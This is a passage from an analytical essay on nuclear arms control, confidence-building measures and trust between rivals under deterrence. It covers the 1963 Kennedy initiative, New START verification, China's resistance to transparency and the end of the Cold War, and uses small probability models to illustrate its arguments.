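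The Soviet government quickly stopped jamming Western radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the full text. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later. Within ten days the two countries agreed to set up a hotline between their governments, and within about six weeks they completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left them free to test underground.

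They then took further steps without negotiating them in detail. Each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and withdrew a modest number of troops from the front lines in central Europe. Bunn notes that neither side verified the other's cuts, though they consulted informally before each announcement. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". The two countries also agreed at the United Nations not to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

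The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who named the episode "the Kennedy experiment," thought it stalled in the autumn partly because American officials had begun to worry that public hopes were getting out of hand. Allies, especially West Germany, were objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviets had also begun to propose steps of their own. Washington could match them and risk losing control of the process, or refuse and weaken the new mood. If Etzioni is right, the experiment stalled because reciprocation had succeeded faster than the American government wanted, not because the Soviet Union had exploited American restraint.

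The episode has several weaknesses as a test of GRIT. Bunn writes that the initiative drew on Osgood's ideas, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Given Bundy's account, it is safer to say that events resembled Osgood's plan than that Kennedy carried it out. The secrecy of the preparations also suggests that a small group was seizing an opportunity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* reports that Kennedy and the speechwriter Ted Sorensen did not tell the Pentagon and the State Department about the speech until the last moment, in case they tried to stop it.

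The Soviet Union was interested in a test ban before Kennedy made his gesture. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) quotes a letter Khrushchev sent shortly before Christmas 1962, proposing to end nuclear tests "once and for all". Negotiators had been trying to agree on a ban for eight years. Both leaders had just come close to nuclear war and had good reason to want calmer relations. The speech may have helped them reach an agreement they already wanted, which is a smaller achievement than changing the mind of a hostile or suspicious rival.

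The gestures also required little sacrifice. Clinton St. Quarterly observes that neither side gave up anything that would restrict its future choices. A hostile government might have made many of the same gestures, so in Kydd's terms they were weak evidence of good intentions, even if they made conversation easier. Bunn says the atmosphere of confrontation changed markedly, which prepared the way for talks on nuclear proliferation and strategic arms. A better atmosphere may have made officials more willing to negotiate without much changing what they expected of the other side, and the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its missile forces later in the decade.

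Still, the two countries made all these moves while keeping deterrents that could inflict terrible damage on each other, and without waiting until they trusted each other. The episode suggests that rivals under deterrence can do more than exchange threats, though it was too short to show whether such cooperation can end a rivalry.

Much larger unilateral steps came in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew American tactical nuclear weapons from around the world, apart from a small force in Europe, and had most of them destroyed. He also removed nuclear weapons from surface ships and took strategic bombers off alert. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, responded with similarly sweeping measures. Bunn calls these the fastest reductions in nuclear arms ever made. But relations had improved a great deal by then, and the Soviet Union was close to collapse. From Kydd's model, we would expect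 bold gestures in such conditions, because a state that thinks its rival is probably benign runs less risk in making them.

President Joe Biden's administration tried a smaller step when relations were much worse. It pledged not to test missiles by destroying satellites, which scatters debris through space. When Bunn wrote in 2023, scores of countries had joined the initiative, but Russia and China had not. They probably learned little about American intentions from the pledge, since the United States has so many satellites that it has a selfish reason to keep space free of debris. Osgood would have recommended another small step, and Bunn suggested several, including taking some American missiles off alert. But Bunn pointed out that Kennedy spoke after the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, whereas Russia was still fighting in Ukraine.

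## How arms control and confidence-building work between armed rivals

Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to guess what the other's gestures meant. Rivals who make an agreement settle beforehand what each will do and often how the other can check it. Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies over their armed forces, whether or not they reduce the number of weapons. It includes confidence-building measures, which make military activity easier to interpret, for example by giving a rival notice of an exercise or letting its officers watch.

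### Interests that enemies share

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) describes their definition of arms control as the most widely used. The definition starts from the observation that a country's military relation with potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of competing in arms, and limiting the violence if war comes.

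A year earlier, in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling had explained how arms control fits with deterrence. New proposals to guard against surprise attack accepted deterrence as "the keystone of our security policy" and were meant to improve it. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate even after being attacked, so it has no need to fire in a hurry. Each side therefore has a reason to want the other's deterrent to be secure. Schelling saw that this reasoning would disturb people who thought of arms control as disarmament. It even implied that weapons able to destroy cities but not missiles could be less aggressive than those able to destroy missiles, because they give neither side an incentive to strike first.

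How far rivals can cooperate depends on how much each minds the other's gains. Suppose a government values a measure at its own benefit minus *k* times its rival's benefit. If *k* is 1, the two are in pure conflict, and no measure can appeal to both. If *k* is 0.8, a hotline that gives each side 10 units of safety is still worth 2 to both. But a limit on missiles that gives one side 7 units and the other 10 is worth −1 to the side that gets 7, which will refuse it. Hostile rivals can therefore agree on measures that benefit them about equally, but they can't agree on lopsided ones until relations improve.

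Donald Brennan, another early theorist, proposed that arms control should reduce existing dangers by more than the risk it adds. A hotline adds almost no risk, but deep cuts in weapons may add a lot if the rival cheats. Governments therefore usually want inspections before they agree to such cuts.

### Hotlines, notices and limits

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, diplomatic messages had taken hours to reach the other capital, and each government had to act without knowing what the other had just decided. A leader can lie over a hotline, so it reveals little about intentions, but it lets a government explain an action before its rival guesses at the reason. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were going to help a damaged US ship,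 the *Liberty*, and not to join the fighting.

The two countries later added nuclear risk reduction centres, which operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the centres helped reassure the Kremlin that America's defensive measures were not directed at Russia, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s, and in 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and required them to signal their manoeuvres. It did not limit the number of ships or their weapons, but it made collisions less likely. Aiming a gun at a ship also became a clearer warning, because captains no longer did it routinely.

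Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including where it would take off and land. A radar operator who has received the notice has little reason to fear an attack when a missile rises from the expected place on the expected day. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

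Troops gathering for an exercise look much like troops gathering for an invasion. European governments on both sides of the Cold War, along with the United States and Canada, dealt with this problem through a series of increasingly strict agreements.

| Agreement | Land exercises that require notice | Length of notice | Outside observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Observers only if the host invites them |
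| Stockholm Document (1986) | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Compulsory invitations to larger exercises; up to three inspections a year, which the host cannot refuse |
| Vienna Document (2011 version) | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | The same at lower thresholds, plus yearly exchanges of data and visits to check them |

Rules that require states to give notice of military exercises help observers judge which troop concentrations are more likely to be preparing for attack, though an attacker could still disguise an invasion force by announcing an exercise. Suppose that one large concentration of troops in 1,000 is preparing to attack. Without the rules, an observer who sees a concentration should put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000. If states give notice of 95 per cent of genuine exercises but only 10 per cent of preparations for attack, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,500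 for a concentration with notice and rises to about 1 in 57 for one without.

A confidence-building measure can give a state good reason to trust its rival less. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces around its borders. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia did not answer, and Russia invaded later that month. The Vienna Document did not prevent the war, but Russia's failure to explain its troops was better evidence of its plans than their presence alone.

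India and Pakistan have maintained one confidence-building measure for decades without becoming friends. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every January, even in the years around the Kargil war of 1999. The arrangement eases each side's fear of an attack on these sites, but it has done little to change what either government thinks of the other.

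Ceilings on weapons limit what each side has to prepare for, but their effect depends on what the negotiators choose to count. The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile. A government could therefore become much more threatening without violating the agreement.

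### New START in practice

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) combined limits on strategic nuclear weapons with notifications and inspections. The United States and Russia signed it in April 2010, and it was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The last limit made it harder for either side to keep spare launchers for a sudden expansion. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the warhead total was not an exact count.

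An earlier treaty had assigned a number of warheads to each type of launcher, as Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. New START instead limited the warheads actually on the missiles, so inspectors had to check them. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how this worked. Twice a year, each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads.

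Each country could make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were of this kind, and the rest covered sites with non-deployed weapons. Both countries used all 18 in the first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For example, the United States notified Russia whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours. By February 2018 the two had made 252 inspections, the most the treaty allowed over seven years, according to the Arms Control Association. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* gives totals of 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications by about the time of the treaty's extension in 2021.

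Counting the warheads on one missile proves little about the others, but it makes lying risky. If a state lied about a share *f* of its missiles, and inspectors chose missiles at random, the chance that *n* inspections would expose a lie would be 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of missiles with false declarations | Chance of exposure in one year (10 inspections) | Chance of exposure in five years (50 inspections) |
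|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.65 | Above 0.99 |

Inspectors would probably miss a few extra warheads, but those would hardly affect the military balance. A state that added hundreds would run a high risk of exposure. The State Department describes the possibility of detection as a deterrent against false declarations. Verification is thus a form of deterrence, in which the penalty is exposure and the other side's response.

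Inspections did not settle every argument. In 2018 both countries were within the limits, Russia with 1,444 warheads and the United States with 1,350. Russia still complained about how the Americans had converted some submarine launchers and B-52H bombers so that they would no longer count toward the limits. The two governments had a joint commission that normally met at least twice a year to deal with such disputes.

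The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* recounts, the United States tried to restart them in 2022 and Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, giving American support for Ukraine as a reason. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped supplying data, and the United States then withheld its own.

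### Trust, or a substitute for it

A government that inspects its rival's missiles does not have to trust the rival about them, but it may learn little about the rival's intentions from finding that it has complied. Suppose a hostile state under inspection would comply with probability 0.90 and a benign one with probability 0.98. An observer who initially thought the rival equally likely to be hostile or benign would, after seeing it comply, lower the probability that it is hostile only from 0.50 to 0.48. Because good inspections make even a hostile state more likely to comply, compliance reveals less about intentions, much as peace does under a strong deterrent.

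The history of New START supports this. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, relations grew steadily worse, but American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's bases as often as the treaty allowed. The visits evidently did not persuade either government that the other meant well, but relations might have deteriorated faster without them.

There is better evidence that verification prevents the additional distrust that comes from not knowing what the other side has. In its report on 2024, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits, but it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, and it could not certify compliance. It acknowledged that inspections and data would have reduced the doubt but not removed it. The loss of inspections increased the doubt, though satellites and other intelligence were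 still good enough to rule out large-scale cheating. The war in Ukraine also made American officials more suspicious for reasons unrelated to warhead counts.

The danger is that planners who lack information will assume the worst. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. An American planner who added the high end of these estimates to the old limit of 1,550 would prepare for about 2,250 warheads, before counting extra weapons on bombers. Russian planners could make a similar calculation, since the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and realistically 400 to 500 to its submarines. Each side's precautions would then help to confirm the other's estimate.

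The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* blames the United States for undermining New START but also credits the treaty with discouraging an arms race and making strategic forces more predictable. The ministry had an interest in looking like the more responsible party, but a government can value the predictability it praised even in a rival it thoroughly distrusts.

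The people who work on arms control may do more to change minds than the limits on weapons do. *The emergence of cooperation* argues that a community of American experts played a key part in creating an international understanding of the purpose of nuclear arms control. Lupovici's account of Soviet officials learning American ideas about deterrence is consistent with this. But officials can agree with their rivals on how to avoid nuclear war and still think those rivals are trying to dominate the world.

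Arms control seems mainly to lower *a*, the distrust that deterrence adds each year, by preventing some of the alarm that weapons cause. Raising *r*, the distrust that everything else removes, requires evidence about motives, which warhead counts seldom provide.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray thought arms control was bound to disappoint. According to LibraryCat's description of his 1992 book *House of Cards*, he saw an "arms control paradox" in which the more motivated states are to fight each other, the less interested they will be in significant limits on their weapons. States with little reason to fight can agree to such limits easily, but don't need them.

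*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) applies the argument to Russia and China. The United States neither wants nor needs an arms treaty with Britain or France. It might want one with Russia or China, but Trachtenberg thinks both want to overturn the existing order, and that their new weapons serve that aim. He quotes a favourite saying of Ronald Reagan's, that countries don't mistrust each other because they are armed, but are armed because they mistrust each other. He also argues that the greatest Soviet build-up of weapons able to attack American missiles came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which American officials had expected to discourage such a build-up.

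*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that many former supporters of binding treaties came to prefer voluntary measures in the 1990s, when relations with Russia were good and long negotiations seemed unnecessary. Russia suspended New START when relations were at their worst. *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion* describes how distrust of the United States has made Beijing less interested in both nuclear restraint and talks.

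But Gray's paradox leaves out most rivals that are neither friends nor determined to fight. American and Soviet leaders set up the hotline within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba, and agreed to SALT I and the Incidents at Sea Agreement while the United States was fighting a Soviet-backed government in Vietnam. Biden and Putin extended New START in 2021, though the two countries were not friends. In the example with *k*, growing hostility first rules out agreements that favour one side and only later those that help both equally. That fits the record better than the general claim that arms control must fail. It also partly supports Gray, because large cuts are the agreements most likely to look lopsided.

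Reagan's saying doesn't settle the matter either, because the weapons may have prolonged the distrust even if the distrust came first. Reagan later signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Gorbachev in 1987. The Soviet build-up after 1972 shows that the 1972 treaty did not produce the restraint Americans hoped for, but it doesn't show what the Soviet Union would have built without that treaty.

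The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that follows Gray, also argues that people who expect arms control to improve political relations put the survival of the process first, which makes Washington reluctant to confront cheating. This has certainly been a temptation. Under New START, however, the United States publicly found Russia in violation, withheld its own data in response and eventually let the treaty expire. Bauer's more modest defence, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, is that arms control remains useful partly because it now also serves transparency and the exchange of information. States can want those even when they would never agree to cut their forces.

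Trachtenberg thinks regular communication is desirable but expects it to expose more disagreements than it resolves. He may be right, but a government that learns exactly where it and its rival disagree may at least stop fearing things the rival never intended.

### Whether arms control makes deterrence permanent

Supporters of disarmament make almost the opposite complaint, that arms control succeeds too well at making nuclear deterrence tolerable. They argue that by calming the public and removing the most frightening features of the arms race, it lets governments keep their weapons permanently. The early theorists gave them grounds for this suspicion. Henry Kissinger, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, wrote that responsible arms control had to determine "not how to eliminate retaliatory forces but how to maintain an equilibrium between them".

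New START also shows how an upper limit can become a target. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries planned their new generations of nuclear weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. In 2018 the United States had 800 launchers and bombers, the most it was allowed. To win Senate votes for the treaty, President Barack Obama's administration had promised to spend heavily on modernising the arsenal, so the treaty that reduced the number of weapons also helped to fund their replacements.

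Official ambitions for disarmament have shrunk too. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, still called a world without nuclear weapons their ultimate goal. Daryl Kimball points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders said nothing as strong when they met in November 2026. The treaty obliges all five powers to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

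A series of treaties helped cut the world's nuclear warheads to roughly 12,000, about a sixth as many as in the mid-1980s. No disarmament campaign has removed nearly as many by other means. Letting arms control lapse has not brought disarmament closer. Since New START expired, governments have mainly discussed whether to build more warheads.

The reply is weaker for the final cuts, from a few hundred warheads to none. In Schelling's theory, secure retaliatory forces keep the peace, and he gives no reason to give them up. Someone who wants to abolish nuclear weapons therefore needs an additional argument. But the objection concerns the weapons more than the distrust, since a relationship could improve a great deal even if both governments permanently kept stable arsenals.

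### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never accepted it, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told diplomats in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits if the United States did. According to *No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*, a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, denied knowing of any informal deal.

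Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned Congress that Russia could pull ahead if both countries began adding warheads to their missiles, as the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reported. Her argument for restraint did not depend on trusting Russia.

Some older measures have outlasted the treaty. The United States and Russia still run their risk reduction centres. In June 2023, four months after Russia suspended New START, they agreed to keep notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises, according to TASS. Such measures help both sides about equally and reveal little that either wants to hide.

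On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, China, Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons. They also declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Their three countries, along with Britain and France, had repeated the 1985 sentence weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the five have held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

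The day before the meeting, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had suggested that a commitment by the leaders, with clear instructions to start expert talks, would be significant. The leaders made the commitment but published no instructions. A week later, according to the Russian news agency Bashinform, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that no separate three-way consultations were scheduled, though the foreign ministries could arrange them.

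China's part in the declaration may matter most. China has long held that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will join them in arms control. Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen. He also suggested mechanisms for communicating in a crisis, which the declaration left out, according to Lebanon24's summary of an American analysis. But leaving a condition out of one speech does not commit China to anything, and a dialogue on risks is a much smaller step than negotiating numbers of weapons.

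### Why China resists transparency

China and the United States held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended them the next year to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that mid-level officials met quietly in 2026 on the sidelines of the five-power dialogue to discuss Chinese forces and American allegations of secret nuclear tests.

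Part of China's reluctance comes from having a smaller arsenal. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, cites estimates of about 600 Chinese warheads, against stockpiles of 3,700 in the United States and 4,400 in Russia. A freeze would make that difference permanent. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the Chinese were willing to stop building if he cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

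The other main reason is that secrecy protects a small force. Suppose a state hides 100 missiles among 400 sites, and an enemy can destroy 200 sites. An enemy that must guess will destroy about 50 missiles, leaving about 50 for retaliation. If the state has published the locations, the enemy can destroy all 100. A state with 1,000 missiles could publish every location and still have 800 left after the same attack. Inspections and detailed data, which reassured Washington and Moscow, could therefore make Beijing less secure. Portal Obronny concludes that China's resistance follows from its doctrine of retaliating only after a nuclear attack and is not a bargaining tactic.

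Keeping missile locations secret protects the missiles, but notice of a test launch or a regular telephone link does not reveal those locations. The argument for secrecy also weakens as the force grows, and the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has political reasons, too, for its reluctance on arms control. *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) reports that Chinese officials want a stable political relationship with the United States before they take up nuclear issues. War on the Rocks' *Rethinking Strategic Stability with China* suggests that Beijing also wants recognition of its status, which American pressure to accept limits does not provide.

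In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (September 2026), Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the two countries are drifting into competition because they interpret the same conduct differently. Each sees its own strategy as a response to the other's, and the other's as more aggressive.

Chinese analysts judge a nuclear strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They object to American policy on both counts, because the United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first and talks of limiting damage to itself, which would mean destroying Chinese missiles before China could fire them. American officials say the United States would use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances, and they deny that it plans to fight a nuclear war. They worry that if China were losing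 a conventional war, it would threaten to use nuclear weapons to make the United States back down. They see China's unexplained build-up as a reason to expect this, despite its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

Zhao calls some of this a classic security dilemma. He sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon, and recommends that each side clarify its aims, show restraint and examine how its own policies look to the other. That advice is sensible, but even if one government clarifies its aims, the other might not believe it. Tiedens (2026), in *Risks of Racing*, finds that Russian and Chinese perceptions of threat change relatively little in response to American actions, partly because of long-standing distrust. If so, American restraint would reassure Beijing only slowly, though an American build-up might also alarm it less than many people expect.

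China may be more willing to accept transparency in practice than in a treaty. It has a launch notification agreement with Russia but has rejected calls for new ones. Yet it voluntarily notified the United States and other countries before testing long-range missiles over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

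## What happened to rivalries conducted under deterrence

Between 1985 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union ended a rivalry of more than forty years, although each could still destroy the other with thousands of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether deterrence delayed this outcome, helped bring it about, or made little difference.

### How the Cold War ended

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, when relations were very bad. He met Reagan in Geneva that November. In Reykjavik in October 1986, they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but failed to agree because of Reagan's plans for missile defence. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the end of the treaty's three-year elimination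 period, according to Brookings (2016). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States.

Soviet troops withdrew from Afghanistan between May 1988 and February 1989. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men without waiting for the West to do the same. The cuts included six tank divisions in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. During 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and the Soviet army did not intervene, though it had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany alone. Germany united inside NATO in October 1990, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

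The United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear deterrents as their relations improved. They signed the first treaty to reduce long-range weapons, START I, only in July 1991. Lebow and Stein (1995), in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, noted that even the further cuts then planned for 2003 would leave Russia with 3,000 warheads and the United States with 3,500. The two sides also kept competing. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the United States used the START talks to tip the nuclear balance in its own favour, and the treaty reflected American ideas about strategic stability much more than Soviet ones.

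### Whether deterrence prolonged the conflict

Lebow and Stein argue that deterrence provoked the Cuban missile crisis and made the Cold War last longer. They reconstructed the crises of 1962 and 1973 from declassified documents and interviews with officials on both sides.

Khrushchev and Kennedy each tried to deter the other by looking strong, and together they produced the Cuban missile crisis, which both wanted to avoid. In the late 1950s Khrushchev made nuclear threats and boasted of a superiority he did not have. Kennedy responded by speeding up the American missile programme in 1961. The United States also placed Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and American officials publicly claimed nuclear superiority. Kennedy considered these measures sensible precautions, but Soviet officials told Lebow and Stein that they felt increasingly insecure. The measures helped persuade Khrushchev that he had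 to protect both Cuba and the Soviet Union, so he sent missiles to Cuba.

Kennedy then publicly warned Khrushchev against putting missiles in Cuba. He believed that Khrushchev had no such plan, and he hoped the warning would relieve domestic pressure to invade the island. Khrushchev went ahead with the deployment in secret. When American intelligence discovered the missiles, accepting them would have badly damaged Kennedy because he had publicly committed himself to opposing them.

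Yet fear of war also helped to end the crisis. The United States had about 3,500 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, but Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that no president would have let even thirty fall on the United States. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and agreed to remove the Jupiters. Lebow and Stein therefore distinguish the strategy of deterrence, which uses build-ups and threats to influence a rival, from the reality of deterrence, the knowledge that nuclear war would be catastrophic for both sides. They blame the strategy for the crisis but think the reality helped to resolve it. They also think the crisis convinced each leader that the other dreaded war, which prepared the way for the first arms control agreements.

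The 1973 crisis did more harm to relations. When a ceasefire failed to stop the fighting between Israel and Egypt, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said he might have to act alone, and the United States put its forces on alert worldwide. Lebow and Stein found that Brezhnev had already ruled out sending troops. The alert therefore deterred nothing, and it left Soviet leaders angry and humiliated.

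Lebow and Stein also compared the nuclear balance from 1947 to 1985 with the seriousness of Soviet challenges, as rated by a panel of scholars and former officials. The challenges were most serious from 1948 to 1952 and from 1959 to 1962, when American superiority was unquestioned. A smaller peak came between 1979 and 1982, when the two sides were roughly equal. If superiority restrained Moscow, the challenges should have been mildest when the United States was furthest ahead.

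This is good evidence that more weapons did not reliably lead to better behaviour, but weaker evidence that the weapons caused the challenges. The fate of Germany and Korea was also least settled in the early years, and would probably have caused serious disputes whatever the nuclear balance.

The claim that deterrence prolonged the Cold War rests partly on a change in the superpowers' disputes. By the 1970s they had largely accepted the borders of Europe, and Lebow and Stein write that new weapons had become the main source of tension. Arms build-ups also helped hardliners in the other country. Khrushchev expected displays of Soviet strength to help the "sober realists" in Washington, but they helped his fiercest American critics. Brezhnev wanted his missiles to prevent nuclear blackmail, but they gave Republicans an argument against the second SALT treaty and, together with the invasion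 of Afghanistan, contributed to Reagan's victory in 1980.

The evidence is most convincing about 1962, because it connects particular American measures to a particular Soviet decision. Even there, officials interviewed thirty years later had some reason to describe their old policy as defensive. Nobody can say how many years deterrence added to the Cold War, because ideology and a divided continent also set the two sides against each other. Lebow and Stein do not want to abolish deterrence, which they call a powerful but dangerous medicine. They think the superpowers took an overdose, and that a few hundred weapons would have kept both sides cautious without causing so much fear.

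### An opportunity in 1960

If distrust prolonged the Cold War, there should have been possible agreements that both sides would have accepted earlier had they trusted each other more. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines a missed opportunity as a situation in which at least one possible agreement would have suited both parties better than no agreement. A failed negotiation is not enough to show a missed opportunity, because the two sides may have wanted incompatible things, in which case more trust would not have helped.

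Suppose an arms agreement is worth 6 to each side if the other complies and −10 if the other cheats. Each should sign only if it thinks the other is at least 62.5 per cent likely to comply. If both would comply 80 per cent of the time, but each thinks the other is only 50 per cent likely to, they will reject an agreement that would have benefited both.

One possible example is Khrushchev's announcement in January 1960 that he would cut the Soviet forces by 1.2 million men, including 250,000 officers. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) used American archives to trace how officials in Washington interpreted Soviet gestures. They read this one quite accurately. CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that Khrushchev seemed to have ruled out general war as a deliberate policy. The officials also saw that he was challenging his own military.

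But they didn't conclude that Soviet aims had changed, and they hardly discussed a reduction of their own. Instead, they discussed Soviet missiles and the lack of inspections. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in April that he saw no fundamental change in the threat to Berlin. Eisenhower approved another spy flight to find out more about the missiles. The Soviets shot down the plane in May, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

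Khrushchev felt able to dismiss so many soldiers because he believed that nuclear missiles would deter an attack, although the Soviet Union had only four operational intercontinental missiles at the time. But the same missiles kept the cut from reassuring the Americans. It is less clear whether the Americans missed an opportunity in Larson's sense. Eisenhower was unwilling to give Khrushchev the settlement he wanted over Berlin, so greater trust might have produced matching troop cuts without ending the quarrel.

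### Whether Gorbachev changed Western beliefs

Kydd applied his theory of costly signals to Gorbachev in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. Kydd argues that Western governments came to trust the Soviet Union because of what Gorbachev gave up, including tank divisions in Eastern Europe. Those divisions would have been very useful for invading the West, so a leader planning an invasion would have wanted to keep them.

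Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, told a Senate committee that anyone who had predicted Gorbachev's 1988 troop cut a week before it was announced would have been called crazy. Analysts had struggled to get others to consider even a possible cut of 50,000 or 60,000 troops. Bowen thinks American officials believed the announcement because Gorbachev had risked his own position. The Soviet military and much of the leadership opposed such cuts, and he had won their agreement to the general policy without telling them the numbers.

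Even so, the gesture was slow to change officials' view of Soviet intentions. The new president, George H. W. Bush, paused to review policy. In January 1989 his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that Gorbachev was using a peace offensive to make trouble in the Western alliance. In a September directive, Bush called for changes in the Soviet military that would be very costly to reverse. American intelligence confirmed in October that Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe as promised. According to Bowen, Bush began to revise his view only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December, three weeks after the Berlin Wall opened.

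American officials worried that Gorbachev had taken too great a risk and might be overthrown by hardliners. This concern limits what any leader can achieve with costly signals. Suppose an official initially thinks that Gorbachev is 50 per cent likely to be benign and 90 per cent likely to stay in power, and that any successor is 20 per cent likely to be benign. The chance of facing a benign Soviet leader is then 47 per cent. If the troop cut raises the official's confidence that Gorbachev is benign to 90 per cent but lowers his chance of staying in power to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises only to 62 per cent. The worry was reasonable, since hardliners did attempt a coup in August 1991.

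The evidence supports Kydd's account, but beliefs changed slowly, and only after a long series of concessions that gave up more and more. This is roughly what the theory predicts when trust starts very low. It also fits the earlier argument that people who distrust a rival discount its good behaviour. Scowcroft, for example, spoke of a peace offensive, much as John Foster Dulles might have.

### Whether Western strength forced the change

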